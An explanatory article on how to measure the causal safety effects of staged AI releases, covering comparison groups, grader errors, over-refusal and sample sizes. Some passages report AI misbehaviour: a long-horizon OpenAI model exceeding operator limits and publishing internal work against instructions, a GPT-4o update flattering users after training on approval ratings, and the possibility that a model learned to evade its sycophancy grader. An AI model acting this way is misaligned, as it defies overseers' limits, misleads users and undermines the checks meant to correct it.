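# Measuring the causal safety effects of staged AI deployments

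## What staged deployments are and why they do not measure safety by themselves

A staged deployment is the release of an AI system to successively larger or different groups. Between stages, the developer looks at what happened and decides whether to widen the release, hold it where it is or withdraw it. Software companies worked this way long before chatbots, because a fault that reaches 1% of users does less harm than one that reaches everybody. AI developers also do it because tests before release cover only prompts and tasks that somebody thought of in advance, and users bring others. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "learning from iterative deployment" among the company's core principles. How much a developer can learn this way depends on whom it puts in each stage and what it compares them with.

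### The forms a stage can take

In a percentage rollout, the developer gives the new version to a set share of users, say 1%, then 5%, then 25%, then everyone. Software usually picks the users by converting each account number into an arbitrary-looking number and switching on the new version for those whose number is below a cut-off, so people who get the new version keep it from day to day.

A canary release is a first stage in which a small share of live traffic gets the new version while the rest keeps the old one. The first step of a percentage rollout is often a canary release. Because both versions run at the same time, engineers can compare them and switch back quickly.

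When a whole organisation has to change at once, the developer deploys in waves, by site or region. A hospital group might put an AI assistant into two hospitals in March and the other ten in May. Google (2026) did something similar when it relabelled AI features in Workspace, its office software. The change reached customers' domains gradually over up to 15 days.

Other developers start with their own staff or with vetted outside partners. Developers can also stage the rollout of things other than models, such as safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned to try new cybersecurity safeguards on a less dangerous model before relying on them for a more dangerous one.

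In 2026, developers first released three of the year's strongest models only to vetted partners, largely because of the models' cybersecurity capabilities. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to named launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software and could use the model to find and fix flaws in it (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, with which it had shared their names (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). McNeal relays a report that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). At the end of September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to some members of its Fairwind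 Program for vetted security teams, prioritising groups including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technology platforms (Diario TI, *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

Access to the models then expanded very differently. Argon's restricted stage lasted 13 days, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, enterprises and consumers on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic extended Mythos Preview in June to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also limited the next Mythos models to vetted organisations.

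An earlier example of staged deployment is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI released a version 8% the size of the full model, then one about a quarter of the size, then one half the size, while selected research institutions studied the full model.

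### Limiting damage and finding failures

A deployment stage can limit damage, reveal unforeseen failures, and show how much a change raises or lowers the rate of harm. Developers tend to discuss these purposes together, but each requires something quite different from the release.

A staged deployment limits damage mostly by exposing fewer conversations to the new version. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and a new version goes badly wrong in one of every 10,000. It would cause 1,000 bad conversations a day if released to everyone, but only 10 if it handled 1% of conversations. If the company takes three days to notice and switch back, the staged release reduces the total from 3,000 to 30. This doesn't require an estimate of the failure rate, but someone has to notice the problem and the old version has to be available.

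The arithmetic holds only if harm grows in proportion to use, and some harms don't. If one capable attacker with access can break into a hospital's systems, releasing to a random 1% of the public is a poor safeguard, because the 1% may include that attacker. Choosing partners by trust may well be the right way to limit damage, but it's a bad way to choose them for measurement, for reasons explained below.

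Finding unforeseen failures requires even less study design, because one case is enough. The clearest published example is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model the company built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI at first let only some of its own staff use the model, under monitoring, and saw behaviour that its tests before deployment had missed. The model kept working on a task where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user, and in doing so it sometimes acted outside the limits its operators had set. In some cases each step looked acceptable, but a person would have refused the sequence as a whole. OpenAI had designed many of its controls around single actions, and tests for models that work on shorter tasks can miss a problem that takes hours to develop.

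OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can halt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it restored limited access. Defenders of staged deployment promise this kind of correction, but a small stage doesn't always contain the damage. In one incident, the model posted work on a public site after OpenAI had told it to share the results only internally. By the time the company took the post down, outsiders had seen the method and begun to build on it.

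OpenAI makes a causal claim, that improving on the new tests "led to safer behavior once deployed in production", but its account does not measure how much the fixes helped. It gives two pieces of evidence. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on, and they caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. The company also saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

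The replay is decent evidence that the monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour that prompted it, but weaker evidence about anything else. OpenAI notes that a replayed session will not always go wrong in the same way, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. The quiet weeks are harder to interpret. The model had changed, the monitor was new, users could see more, and presumably everyone with access knew what had gone wrong the last time and may have given the model tamer tasks. The fixes probably helped, but fewer or easier tasks could have produced the same result, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of sessions before or after.

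### The outcome nobody sees

To say that a change made a system safer is to compare what happened to the people who got it with what would have happened to the same people over the same days without it. The second outcome never happens and is called the counterfactual.

Statisticians write this down as follows. Let Y be an outcome for one user over one week, with Y = 1 if the user has a harmful conversation and Y = 0 if not. Give each user two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome if this user gets the new version, and Y(0), the outcome if the same user keeps the old one. The change affects the user by Y(1) − Y(0). The treatment effect for a population is the average of that difference, with E standing for "average over the population":

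E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

If the result is 0.0002, the new version causes two extra users in every 10,000 to have a harmful conversation that week. Nobody can calculate this effect directly, because we can observe only one of Y(1) and Y(0) for each user. So every study of a staged deployment needs a comparison group whose outcomes stand in for the missing Y(0) of the treated group, the users who got the change.

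Tests before release don't solve this problem. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) argues that a capability alone does not show whether harm will follow, because that depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and under what circumstances. In its example of misinformation, a test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether anyone is deceived depends on the reader, the setting and how clearly the product labels its output. In the notation above, Y is an outcome for a person using the system, and these tests include no such person.

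Without a comparison group, counting incident reports during a stage to see whether they rose can give the wrong answer. In an invented example, 1 in 10,000 everyday conversations and 10 in 10,000 conversations about health turn harmful on the old version of a company's chatbot. The new version doubles both rates. The company releases it first to a group of customers who produce half the usual traffic and ask fewer health questions. The new design also moves the "report" button into a menu, so the share of harmful conversations that users report drops from 50% to 40%.

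| | Week before, all customers, old version | Stage week, first customers, new version | Stage week, first customers, had they kept the old version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday conversations | 800,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Health conversations | 200,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful conversations | 280 | 190 | 95 |
| Harmful per 10,000 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Reports received | 140 | 76 | about 48 |

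The new version doubles the rate of harm, but the company's week-to-week comparisons don't show this. User reports fall from 140 one week to 76 the next, so the company concludes that the new version is nearly twice as safe. Dividing by the number of conversations accounts for the drop in traffic, but reports then rise only from 1.4 to about 1.5 per 10,000, which most teams would put down to noise. If graders (people or models that label outputs as harmful or not) review the conversations instead, harm rises by 36%, from 2.8 to 3.8 per 10,000, which is still well short of the true increase. The doubling appears only when comparing the middle column (3.8) with the last (1.9), which describes a hypothetical week that the company cannot observe.

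The error can also run the other way. Suppose the new version had been no worse, but the company had asked its first customers to report anything odd, and they had reported every harmful conversation instead of half. Reports per conversation would then have doubled for the same users. Companies often do ask early testers for such reports.

The shift towards customers who ask fewer health questions is an example of confounding: a difference between groups, other than the change itself, that also affects the outcome. Its size can be written out. With a vertical bar for "among", and "new" and "old" for the people who got each version, the difference that a company observes is

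E[Y | new] − E[Y | old] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | new] + ( E[Y(0) | new] − E[Y(0) | old] )

The first term on the right is the effect of the change on the people who got it. The bracket is the confounding, or how much the two groups would have differed if both had stayed on the old version. In the table, with conversations as the units, the observed difference of 3.8 − 2.8 = 1.0 per 10,000 is the sum of an effect of 3.8 − 1.9 = 1.9 and confounding of 1.9 − 2.8 = −0.9. More data makes the estimate of the left-hand side more precise but does not separate the two terms on the right.

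### Chance and trust

Random assignment removes the bracketed term. If a random draw decides who gets the new version, treatment is unrelated to what people ask about, how heavily they use the product or how careful they are, so the two groups have the same Y(0) on average. This holds even for differences the company hasn't thought of, which is the main advantage over adjusting for a list of known factors. Since both groups use the product over the same days, a holiday or a news story that changes what people ask affects them alike.

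If the invented chatbot's users are instead assigned to the two versions at random, each version gets about half of the million conversations in a normal week, with about 400,000 everyday conversations and 100,000 about health. The old version produces about 140 harmful conversations and the new one about 280, so the comparison shows the doubling. In small groups, chance can still make the mix of conversations uneven, but larger samples reduce this problem.

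The effect here is 2.8 extra harmful conversations per 10,000, while the table gave 1.9. Both are correct, because the table's figure is for the first customers, who ask little about health, and the figure from the draw is for everybody. Researchers therefore have to specify the estimand in advance, meaning exactly which change they are estimating the effect of, for whom, on what outcome and over what time.

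Random assignment does not fix every problem. Everyone who gets the new version also gets its hidden report button, so a company that relied on user reports would receive 70 from the half of users on the old version and 112 from the half on the new one, a rise of 60% when the harm had doubled. Random assignment also doesn't help with a harm that nobody is counting, as with the over-flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. And a percentage rollout has these advantages only if the users are chosen at random. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google's release order put paying API customers (those who build on the model through its programming interface) and subscribers to its most expensive plan next after the security partners, and people who pay more for a product use it differently.

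Assigning access by trust is close to the opposite of assigning it at random, because the developer selects people for characteristics that affect harm. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track what employees do with it, and may use it only for defensive work and research. Each of these conditions reduces misuse regardless of the model. In an invented example, the public commits 10 serious misuses per 100,000 accounts on the old model, while vetted teams would commit 1 on the old model and 2 on the new one. Comparing vetted teams on the new model with the public on the old one gives 2 − 10 = −8, an apparent 80% reduction in misuse. But the new model doubles misuse among the vetted teams, so its effect is 2 − 1 = +1, and the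 remaining 1 − 10 = −9 is confounding.

For other outcomes, a preview with trusted users can overstate the rate among the public. OpenAI wanted the GPT-5.6 preview to show whether its safeguards constrain misuse and also "whether legitimate users can still complete normal work", and it warned that wrong blocks were most likely where defensive and offensive work look alike. Security professionals do such work routinely, so a preview full of them would turn up many wrong blocks. That would help OpenAI fix the safeguard, but the rate of wrong blocks would be far higher than the public would experience.

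None of this is an argument against vetted access as a precaution, and Anthropic and Google said openly that they wanted to give defenders a head start. But a developer can pursue that aim and still measure some safety effects. Fairwind has more than 650 partners, according to Diario TI, and only some of them got Argon at first. Google could have given access to the governments and infrastructure operators it most wanted to protect, then chosen at random from the remaining partners for whom it had no strong preference. The partners not chosen would have formed a comparison group that had passed the same checks and could be observed over the same days. Some organisations might have got access later than under another rule. With a restricted stage of 13 days, that delay would have been short, but so would the time for observing any effects. An effect measured this way would apply to vetted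 security teams, not to members of the public who set out to misuse the model.

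## Choosing the comparison and the harms to count

Random assignment gives a developer two groups that differ only by chance and by the change being tested. The developer still has to choose what the comparison group gets instead and which harms to count in both groups. These choices are part of the estimand. OpenAI got one of them wrong in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update that had done well in a live experiment and withdrew it within days.

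### New model, safeguard or access

Developers may use a staged release to learn whether a new model is safer than the one it replaces, whether a safeguard reduces harm, or how having the system at all affects people. The table gives an example of each question for an invented chatbot company.

| | New model against old | Safeguard on against off | Access against no access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
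| Change | Model B replaces model A | A filter blocks dangerous answers | A companion chatbot |
| Comparison group | Users who keep model A | Users of the same model without the filter | People without the chatbot, who do whatever they would do otherwise |
| Population | All current users | Users with a conversation the filter would block | Adults on the waiting list |
| Unit | User | User, from the first such conversation | Person |
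| Time | Four weeks | The following week | Six months |
| Outcome | At least one harmful conversation | Getting the dangerous content by any route | Score on a loneliness questionnaire |

A new model can reduce harm compared with its predecessor and still increase harm compared with no chatbot. Suppose that 30 more users in every 10,000 come to harm with model A than with no chatbot, and 20 more with model B. Replacing A with B reduces the number harmed by 10 in every 10,000, but access to B still adds 20 compared with no chatbot. "Safer than our previous model" compares B only with A, and it is less reassuring the worse A was.

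The choice of unit can reverse a result too. Suppose users of the old model have 10 conversations a week, and 3 in 10,000 of those turn harmful. Users of the new model like it better and have 15 conversations a week, of which 2.5 in 10,000 turn harmful. The new model's rate of harm per conversation is 17% lower, but harmful conversations per 10,000 users rise from 30 to 37.5 a week, an increase of 25%. A company deciding whether to give people the new model should measure harm per user, because the extra conversations are an effect of the model.

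To measure a safeguard's effect, the comparison group needs the same model without the safeguard and with everything else unchanged, because models refuse some requests on their own. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separately counted refusals by a guardrail (a filter in front of the model) and refusals by the model behind it. The guardrail accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of refusals, depending on the input it received. In one test, two guarded systems looked about equally safe, refusing 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, but the model produced all 91 of the second system's refusals.

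The developer also has to record outcomes the same way in both groups. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting at Anthropic switched off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the logging. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms. With logging on, Anthropic could at least have counted how often the filters would have acted, though the contractors who wrote those chats aren't typical users.

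Studies of access have to specify what the comparison group does instead. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either a companion chatbot or word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect socially on days 7 and 14. This is useful evidence about three weeks of brief daily use compared with word games, but it shows little about the effects of talking to a chatbot for hours a day over a year.

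### Offered, used and triggered

People often don't use what a company offers them. Suppose a company offers a companion mode to 10,000 randomly chosen users and 2,000 open it. Over the next month, 120 of the 10,000 show signs of distress in a conversation, against 100 of 10,000 users without the offer. The effect of the offer is 20 extra cases per 10,000, or 0.2 percentage points. Statisticians call this the intent-to-treat effect. If the offer changed nothing for the 8,000 who never opened the mode, all 20 extra cases fall among the 2,000 who did, so the effect of using it is

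effect of the offer ÷ share who use it = 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 percentage point.

Releasing a feature means offering it, so the effect of the offer is the relevant one for deciding whether to release it. A doctor or a parent would instead want to know the effect of using it.

Comparing the 2,000 with the 8,000 could mislead us about the effect of use, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely to open a companion mode. The same problem affects a study of 981 people that OpenAI and MIT ran for a month in 2024. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already doing badly may have used the chatbot more.

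A safeguard is an extreme case because it leaves nearly all conversations alone. A better method than dividing is to run the filter in both groups, record whether it would have acted, and let it act only in the treated group. The developer then compares only the conversations where the filter acted or would have acted. Experimenters call this a triggered analysis.

In an invented example, the filter would act in 0.5% of conversations. Of those, 20% turn harmful with the filter off and 5% with it on. Multiplying that 15-point drop by 0.5% gives the effect across all conversations, 75 fewer harmful ones per 100,000. By a rule of thumb in *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), leaving out conversations where the filter wouldn't act divides the variance by one over the share triggered, so it falls about 20-fold when 5% trigger. That rule suits outcomes such as spending, which vary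 a lot even among people the change doesn't affect. Harm tends to be concentrated where the filter acts. If the other 99.5% of conversations turn harmful at a rate of only 20 per 100,000, leaving them out cuts the variance by about a third, not the 200-fold the rule would give.

The method works only if being in the treated group doesn't change who triggers. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) recommends comparing the number of triggered units between groups before relying on the analysis. A filter experiment can fail this check when users whose requests are blocked reword them and trigger the filter again, which adds triggered conversations to the treated group. Counting each user from their first triggered conversation avoids this problem.

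Triggered users also differ from everyone else. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) warns that triggered analysis describes only the people who happened to trigger, while the business usually wants to know about its whole target population. The paper reweights the triggered results to represent that population. Triggered analysis also suits only changes that leave other conversations untouched. A new model changes every answer, so a developer comparing it with the old model has to analyse all users.

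### From the model's words to the people it affects

Graders' labels on the model's outputs are the outcome closest to the change. Companies report them most because they are plentiful and quick to collect. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% drop in unsatisfactory responses to sensitive conversations. But labels can't show whether anybody believed the answer or acted on it. They also miss effects that build up over weeks and harms that nobody has written a category for.

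Logs also record what users do after a response, such as rephrasing, leaving, pressing a thumbs-down button or coming back the next day, but this behavior is hard to interpret. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs from 15 models to estimate how refusals affect whether people continue chatting. With GPT-3.5-turbo on risky prompts, refused users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue (the estimate was 8 points, with large uncertainty). Continuing doesn't necessarily mean that they accepted the refusal, since 78% of their next non-empty messages retried or escalated the refused request. Daily return is also ambiguous, because people come back to a tool they depend on as well as to one they find useful.

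Harm to users themselves, such as distress, delusions, lost money or a bad medical decision, leaves only traces in logs, so a company has to look for it. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but not for psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. After August the company did look, and it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people.

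The developer has to ask users about the remaining harms, usually by sending a short questionnaire to randomly chosen members of both groups on the same days and following up later. It should draw the sample when users are first assigned and contact them outside the product, because a survey inside the app misses anyone who has stopped using it. If the new version drives distressed people away, the users who remain will look healthier. The developer should also compare response rates between the groups. For serious outcomes, it can ask permission to interview people or consult their medical records.

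Harm to third parties is the hardest to observe. The victim of a scam written with a chatbot is in neither group and may never have used the product. Developers can open a reporting channel to non-users, collect abuse reports from other platforms, police and security firms, and trace the reports to accounts where possible. They will be unable to trace many reports, but this biases the comparison between groups less than it biases the total, provided that tracing works equally well in both. The bigger problem is that a small stage may produce no such cases at all.

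Most studies need a near outcome that is common enough for a change to be detectable during the stage, and at least one outcome further out that could contradict it. How common the near outcome must be depends on the sample size, which the next section covers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated the personality of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, several times in its first year. For the April 2025 update, engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared them in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the outcomes measured in these tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its answers and, according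 to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back every day.

Before release, HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's leaders weighed the testers' unease against good metrics and decided to release HH.

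The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back overnight and paying users got it back during Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

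Users probably did prefer HH, as the A/B test found. But OpenAI was measuring approval, and a flattering model wins approval. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Thumbs ratings were then among the test's outcomes, and a test can't show that a model has learned to score well on a measure if it evaluates the model by that same measure. The time horizon was also too short. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

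The comparison group was also a problem, because it was presumably using GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to. CEO Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, so GG was too. Even if the test had measured sycophancy, it would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was the general default for only a few days, so most of those cases can't be attributed to HH alone. Nobody was measuring distress in either group, so how much harm HH added is unknown.

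Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its live experiments and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers, who may well spot faults but can't represent all users.

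By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in live traffic, which it had not done in April. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, the new default model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. The reliability of these figures depends on the grader that decided which answers were sycophantic.

### When the grader makes mistakes

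Graders err in two ways. They miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones. Write p for the true rate of harm. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

Suppose a very good grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 35 in every 100,000 conversations on the old version are harmful, the grader flags 31.5 of them and about 100 harmless ones, a total of 131.5. If 70 in every 100,000 are harmful on the new version, it flags 63 of them and about 100 harmless ones, a total of 162.9. The flagged rate rises by only 24% even though the rate of harm has doubled.

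Grader errors distort the absolute difference much less than the percentage. The observed gap of 31.4 per 100,000 is close to the true gap of 35 because the false alarms cancel when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. A developer with an uncorrected grader should therefore report the difference per 100,000 and distrust the percentage.

Solving the formula for p undoes the error:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

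*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two error rates from human-labelled conversations and widens the confidence interval to reflect their uncertainty. When harms are rare, that uncertainty can be larger than the harm rate itself. The example grader would flag about five of 5,000 harmless conversations, and five flags are consistent with a false-positive rate from about 0.03% to 0.23%. If the false-positive rate were estimated at 0.14%, the formula would give a negative harm rate for the old version.

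A less laborious remedy is to have people read every conversation the grader flags in both groups, without knowing which group each came from. In the example, that means reading about 294 of 200,000 conversations. Removing the false alarms leaves 31.5 and 63 per 100,000, which shows the doubling. This method still omits anything the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a live transaction-handling system where the grader flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In that case, reviewers would have no flagged items to read, and the correction formula would also give zero or less. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of unflagged conversations.

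The problem is worse if the new model changes the grader's error rates. Suppose harm stays at 35 per 100,000 conversations, but the new model discusses dangerous topics more openly while refusing to help, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.13%. The observed rate rises from 131.5 to 161.5 per 100,000, almost as much as if harm had doubled. A change in error rates can also hide a real increase in harm. If harm doubles but the new model phrases harmful answers so smoothly that the grader's sensitivity halves to 45%, the grader flags 31.5 harmful conversations per 100,000 in each group, and even checking every flag shows no change.

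A human-labelled sample can correct for this if it comes from both groups and the developer analyses each group separately. The simplest method takes the grader's average over all conversations and adds the average difference between human and grader labels in the sample. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used this estimator, which machine-learning researchers call prediction-powered inference (PPI), since the 1970s. She also shows that if a researcher calculates one correction from both groups pooled and applies it to each, the correction cancels in the comparison and leaves a bias equal to the gap between the grader's average errors in the two groups. In the example of the more open model, that bias is 30 per 100,000. Labelling more conversations doesn't shrink it, but correcting each group from its own sample removes it.

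*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be with real models. Two AI graders scored two models' answers to biology questions whose correct answers were known. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared between the models put it 33 points behind. Correcting each model separately put the first model about 15 points ahead, which was the right direction but too large a gap. These graders were poor, in one case barely better than chance on one model's answers, so a good safety grader should distort the comparison much less. But when the harm is rare, a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate is enough to mislead.

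GPT-5's sycophancy result is open to the same doubt. During training, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. If the grader in the live test was similar to the one in training, the new model may have learned both to flatter less and to avoid what the grader detects. Human labels on a random sample of answers from each model would help settle this. OpenAI's account of the result gives no error rates for the grader on either model.

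Sometimes a random sample isn't available, for instance because reviewers may read only the conversations of users who consented. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) develops an estimator for this situation, but any such method must make assumptions about how the people whose outcomes were checked differ from the rest.

### Counting wrong refusals

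A safeguard that blocks every conversation reduces harm to zero, so a study that counts only harm will make more blocking look better. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a system refuses or blocks, measures the downside of blocking.

Researchers often measure wrongful blocking with XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous. These requests are deliberately difficult, so the scores are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will be wrongly blocked. *PGuard* (2026) reports average wrong-block rates of about 6% to 15% for different versions of its filter on these sets, but 3.7% to 5.1% on real harmless text requests and under 1% on harmless requests that included images.

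A company can measure how often a filter would flag its own users by running it on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them, which engineers call a shadow deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer filters for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. The two figures come from different times and samples, and some flags may have been correct, but the gap is large enough that the newer filters very probably block fewer harmless conversations.

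Shadow deployment can't show how a refusal affects the user. Randomising refusals is awkward because the comparison group would have to get answers to risky requests, and companies that rent a model can't change how it refuses. Kireyev instead uses the randomness in a model's responses, which makes it refuse some requests and answer others that are nearly identical. For 7 of the 13 combinations of model and user pool with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. Simply comparing refused and answered users can give an estimate that is far off. For Koala-13b, this comparison gave a drop of 21 points, which fell to 3 after adjusting for the content of the request. The logs come mostly from enthusiasts and testers, so the size of the effect may differ in other products. Some users who leave after a refusal may have been refused for good reason,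 so counting these departures as harm requires labelling whether each request was harmless.

Without planned measurement, wrong refusals tend to surface as complaints. Users filed more than 30 reports about Anthropic's coding tool on GitHub in April 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. These reports show that the problem exists, but not how many harmless requests went through for each one blocked.

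Companies often measure a safeguard's benefits and downsides on different conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving ChatGPT short notes about signs of risk in earlier conversations. It reports a 39% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm on difficult tests where the risk showed only across several conversations, and no meaningful user preference either way in ordinary chats. Checking ordinary chats is good practice, but preference is a weak measure of a safeguard's downsides, since a few people who wrongly get a cautious answer hardly change the average. HH also did well on this kind of measure.

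It is better to count prevented harms and wrongly blocked conversations in the same traffic. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 35 that would turn harmful, and a filter stops 28 of them. If it also blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, it makes about 50 wrong blocks, or just under two for each harm prevented. At 0.38% it makes about 380, or nearly 14 for each. A company might readily accept 14 wrong blocks to stop someone making nerve gas, but it probably shouldn't accept even two to stop a rude joke.

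## Working out how many users and how long

A stage that is too small will usually miss a real rise in harm, and the developer may then conclude that the new version is no more harmful than the old one. The developer should therefore work out beforehand how many conversations it needs, based on the old version's rate of harm, the smallest change worth detecting, and how often it can tolerate a wrong answer.

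Suppose graders find 35 harmful conversations in every 100,000 on the old version of a chatbot, and the company wants to detect a 50% rise, to 52.5.

### Counting conversations

Write p1 and p2 for the true rates of harm on the old and new versions, and let each version handle n conversations. Chance makes the measured rate in each group vary around the true rate, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When harm is rare, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so the difference between the two measured rates has a variance of about (p1 + p2)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

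SE = √((p1 + p2) ÷ n)

The company treats a difference as real if it is larger than z_α/2 standard errors. With the usual value of 1.96, two equally harmful versions produce a false alarm 5% of the time, half of them in each direction. If the new version really is worse, the measured difference will scatter around the true one, and the company wants it to clear the threshold 80% of the time. That 80% is the statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. To reach it, the true difference has to lie another z_β = 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

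p2 − p1 = (z_α/2 + z_β) × SE

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n per group ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (p1 + p2) ÷ (p1 − p2)²

In the example this is 7.85 × 0.000875 ÷ 0.000175², or about 224,000 conversations per group. The calculation holds only if the company tests the result once, at the end, because repeated checking raises the false-alarm rate.

With 224,000 conversations on each version, the company should expect about 78 harmful ones on the old version and 118 on the new one, or 196 in total. Detecting a 50% rise takes roughly that many cases, however rare the harm is, so a harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many conversations. The number of conversations needed depends even more on the size of the rise. Detecting a doubling takes 67,000 conversations per group, while detecting a 25% rise takes 807,000.

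Grading errors increase these numbers. If a company relied only on flags from the example grader, which has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would need about 884,000 conversations per group, because false alarms add noise to both groups. If people checked every flag and discarded the false alarms, it would need about 249,000.

An even split is the most efficient design, but a canary release is far from even. When the groups differ in size, the variance of the difference is p1 ÷ (conversations on the old version) + p2 ÷ (conversations on the new version). The table applies this to a chatbot with a million conversations a week. The last column shows how many extra harmful conversations the new version would cause by the end of the test if it were 50% worse.

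| Share on the new version | Conversations on the new version | Conversations in total | Weeks | Extra harmful conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 135,000 | 13.5 million | 13.5 | 24 |
| 5% | 139,000 | 2.8 million | 2.8 | 24 |
| 10% | 145,000 | 1.4 million | 1.4 | 25 |
| 25% | 164,000 | 660,000 | 0.7 | 29 |
| 50% | 224,000 | 450,000 | 0.4 | 39 |

In a 1% canary, the comparison group is so large that its chance error hardly matters, but the new version still has to handle 135,000 conversations to measure a moderate rise, which takes three months. Going from 1% to 10% cuts the time by about nine-tenths and leads to one extra harmful conversation, because the new version has to handle nearly the same number of conversations either way.

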